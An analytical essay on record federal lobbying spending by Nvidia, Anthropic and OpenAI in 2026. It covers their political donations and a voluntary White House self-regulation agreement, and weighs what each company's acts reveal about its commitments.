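Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The comparison is approximate because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the labs use the one in the lobbying statute. Anthropic's spending rose from $1.6 million in the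 first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), to $1.97 million in the second, according to *openai anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* (2026). Its total for the first nine months was therefore about $5.7 million.

These sums are tiny for the companies. Nvidia earns its quarterly lobbying budget in about two and a half minutes, and Anthropic earns its own in less than 20. The amount spent is therefore almost no evidence of how strongly a company holds its views. The subjects it lobbies on are more useful. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, even though Altman has said the labs can start working together without an exemption. He may want legal certainty for something he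 already considers legal. The filing doesn't settle this because, as Exame points out, listing a subject doesn't show which side a company took.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the case when he says in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic spends nearly as much on lobbying as Nvidia and asks for more regulation, at least of frontier models and chip exports. In February 2026 it also gave $20 million, about three and a half times what it spent on lobbying in nine months, to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

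More money has gone toward opposing strict regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Little more than a year later, Brockman and Altman signed the essay calling for limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may want limits that labs agree on among themselves and no state can enforce. His next donations will be better evidence of his position than another essay, especially if the group has to choose between candidates who support the FRONTIER Act and candidates who oppose it.

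Nvidia's largest known political gift is separate from its lobbying. Senator Warren said at the December hearing that the company had pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, about five times its lobbying budget for 2025. She added that Huang had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him. Trump later intervened with Nvidia's board to get Huang his job back. Companies often give money to stay on good terms with a president, whatever their policies, and Warren did not show that these gifts bought a decision. Export licence records could help show whether they did. If the officials responsible repeatedly advised against sales and political appointees approved them after a call from Nvidia, that would be hard to explain innocently.

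### The same questions for every company

| Act | Cost to the company | Can the company undo it? | Does it limit later choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia makes tracking compulsory for overseas neoclouds | Small, unless customers leave | Yes, by changing its terms | Slightly, because it can hardly call tracking infeasible again |
| Nvidia gives computing time to British researchers | Less than five hours of revenue | It could stop before the five years end | No |
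| Anthropic delays a training run | Possibly billions of dollars | It can restart whenever it likes, but can't recover the lost weeks | No |
| Anthropic gives $20 million to a political group | Small | No | Only if the candidates win and pass laws that bind it |
| OpenAI moves computing power to safety | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Anthropic supports a government power to stop training | Little now, perhaps a lot later | Until the law passes | Yes, once the law passes |

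The voluntary acts do little to bind the companies that took them. In one of them, executives of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House on 29 September 2026 to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Infobae reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so each company remains free to decide what counts as an audit. But outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, what the auditor may examine and whether anyone publishes the findings. If a company published an audit that criticised its own safety work, that would be much better evidence of good faith than signing the agreement was.
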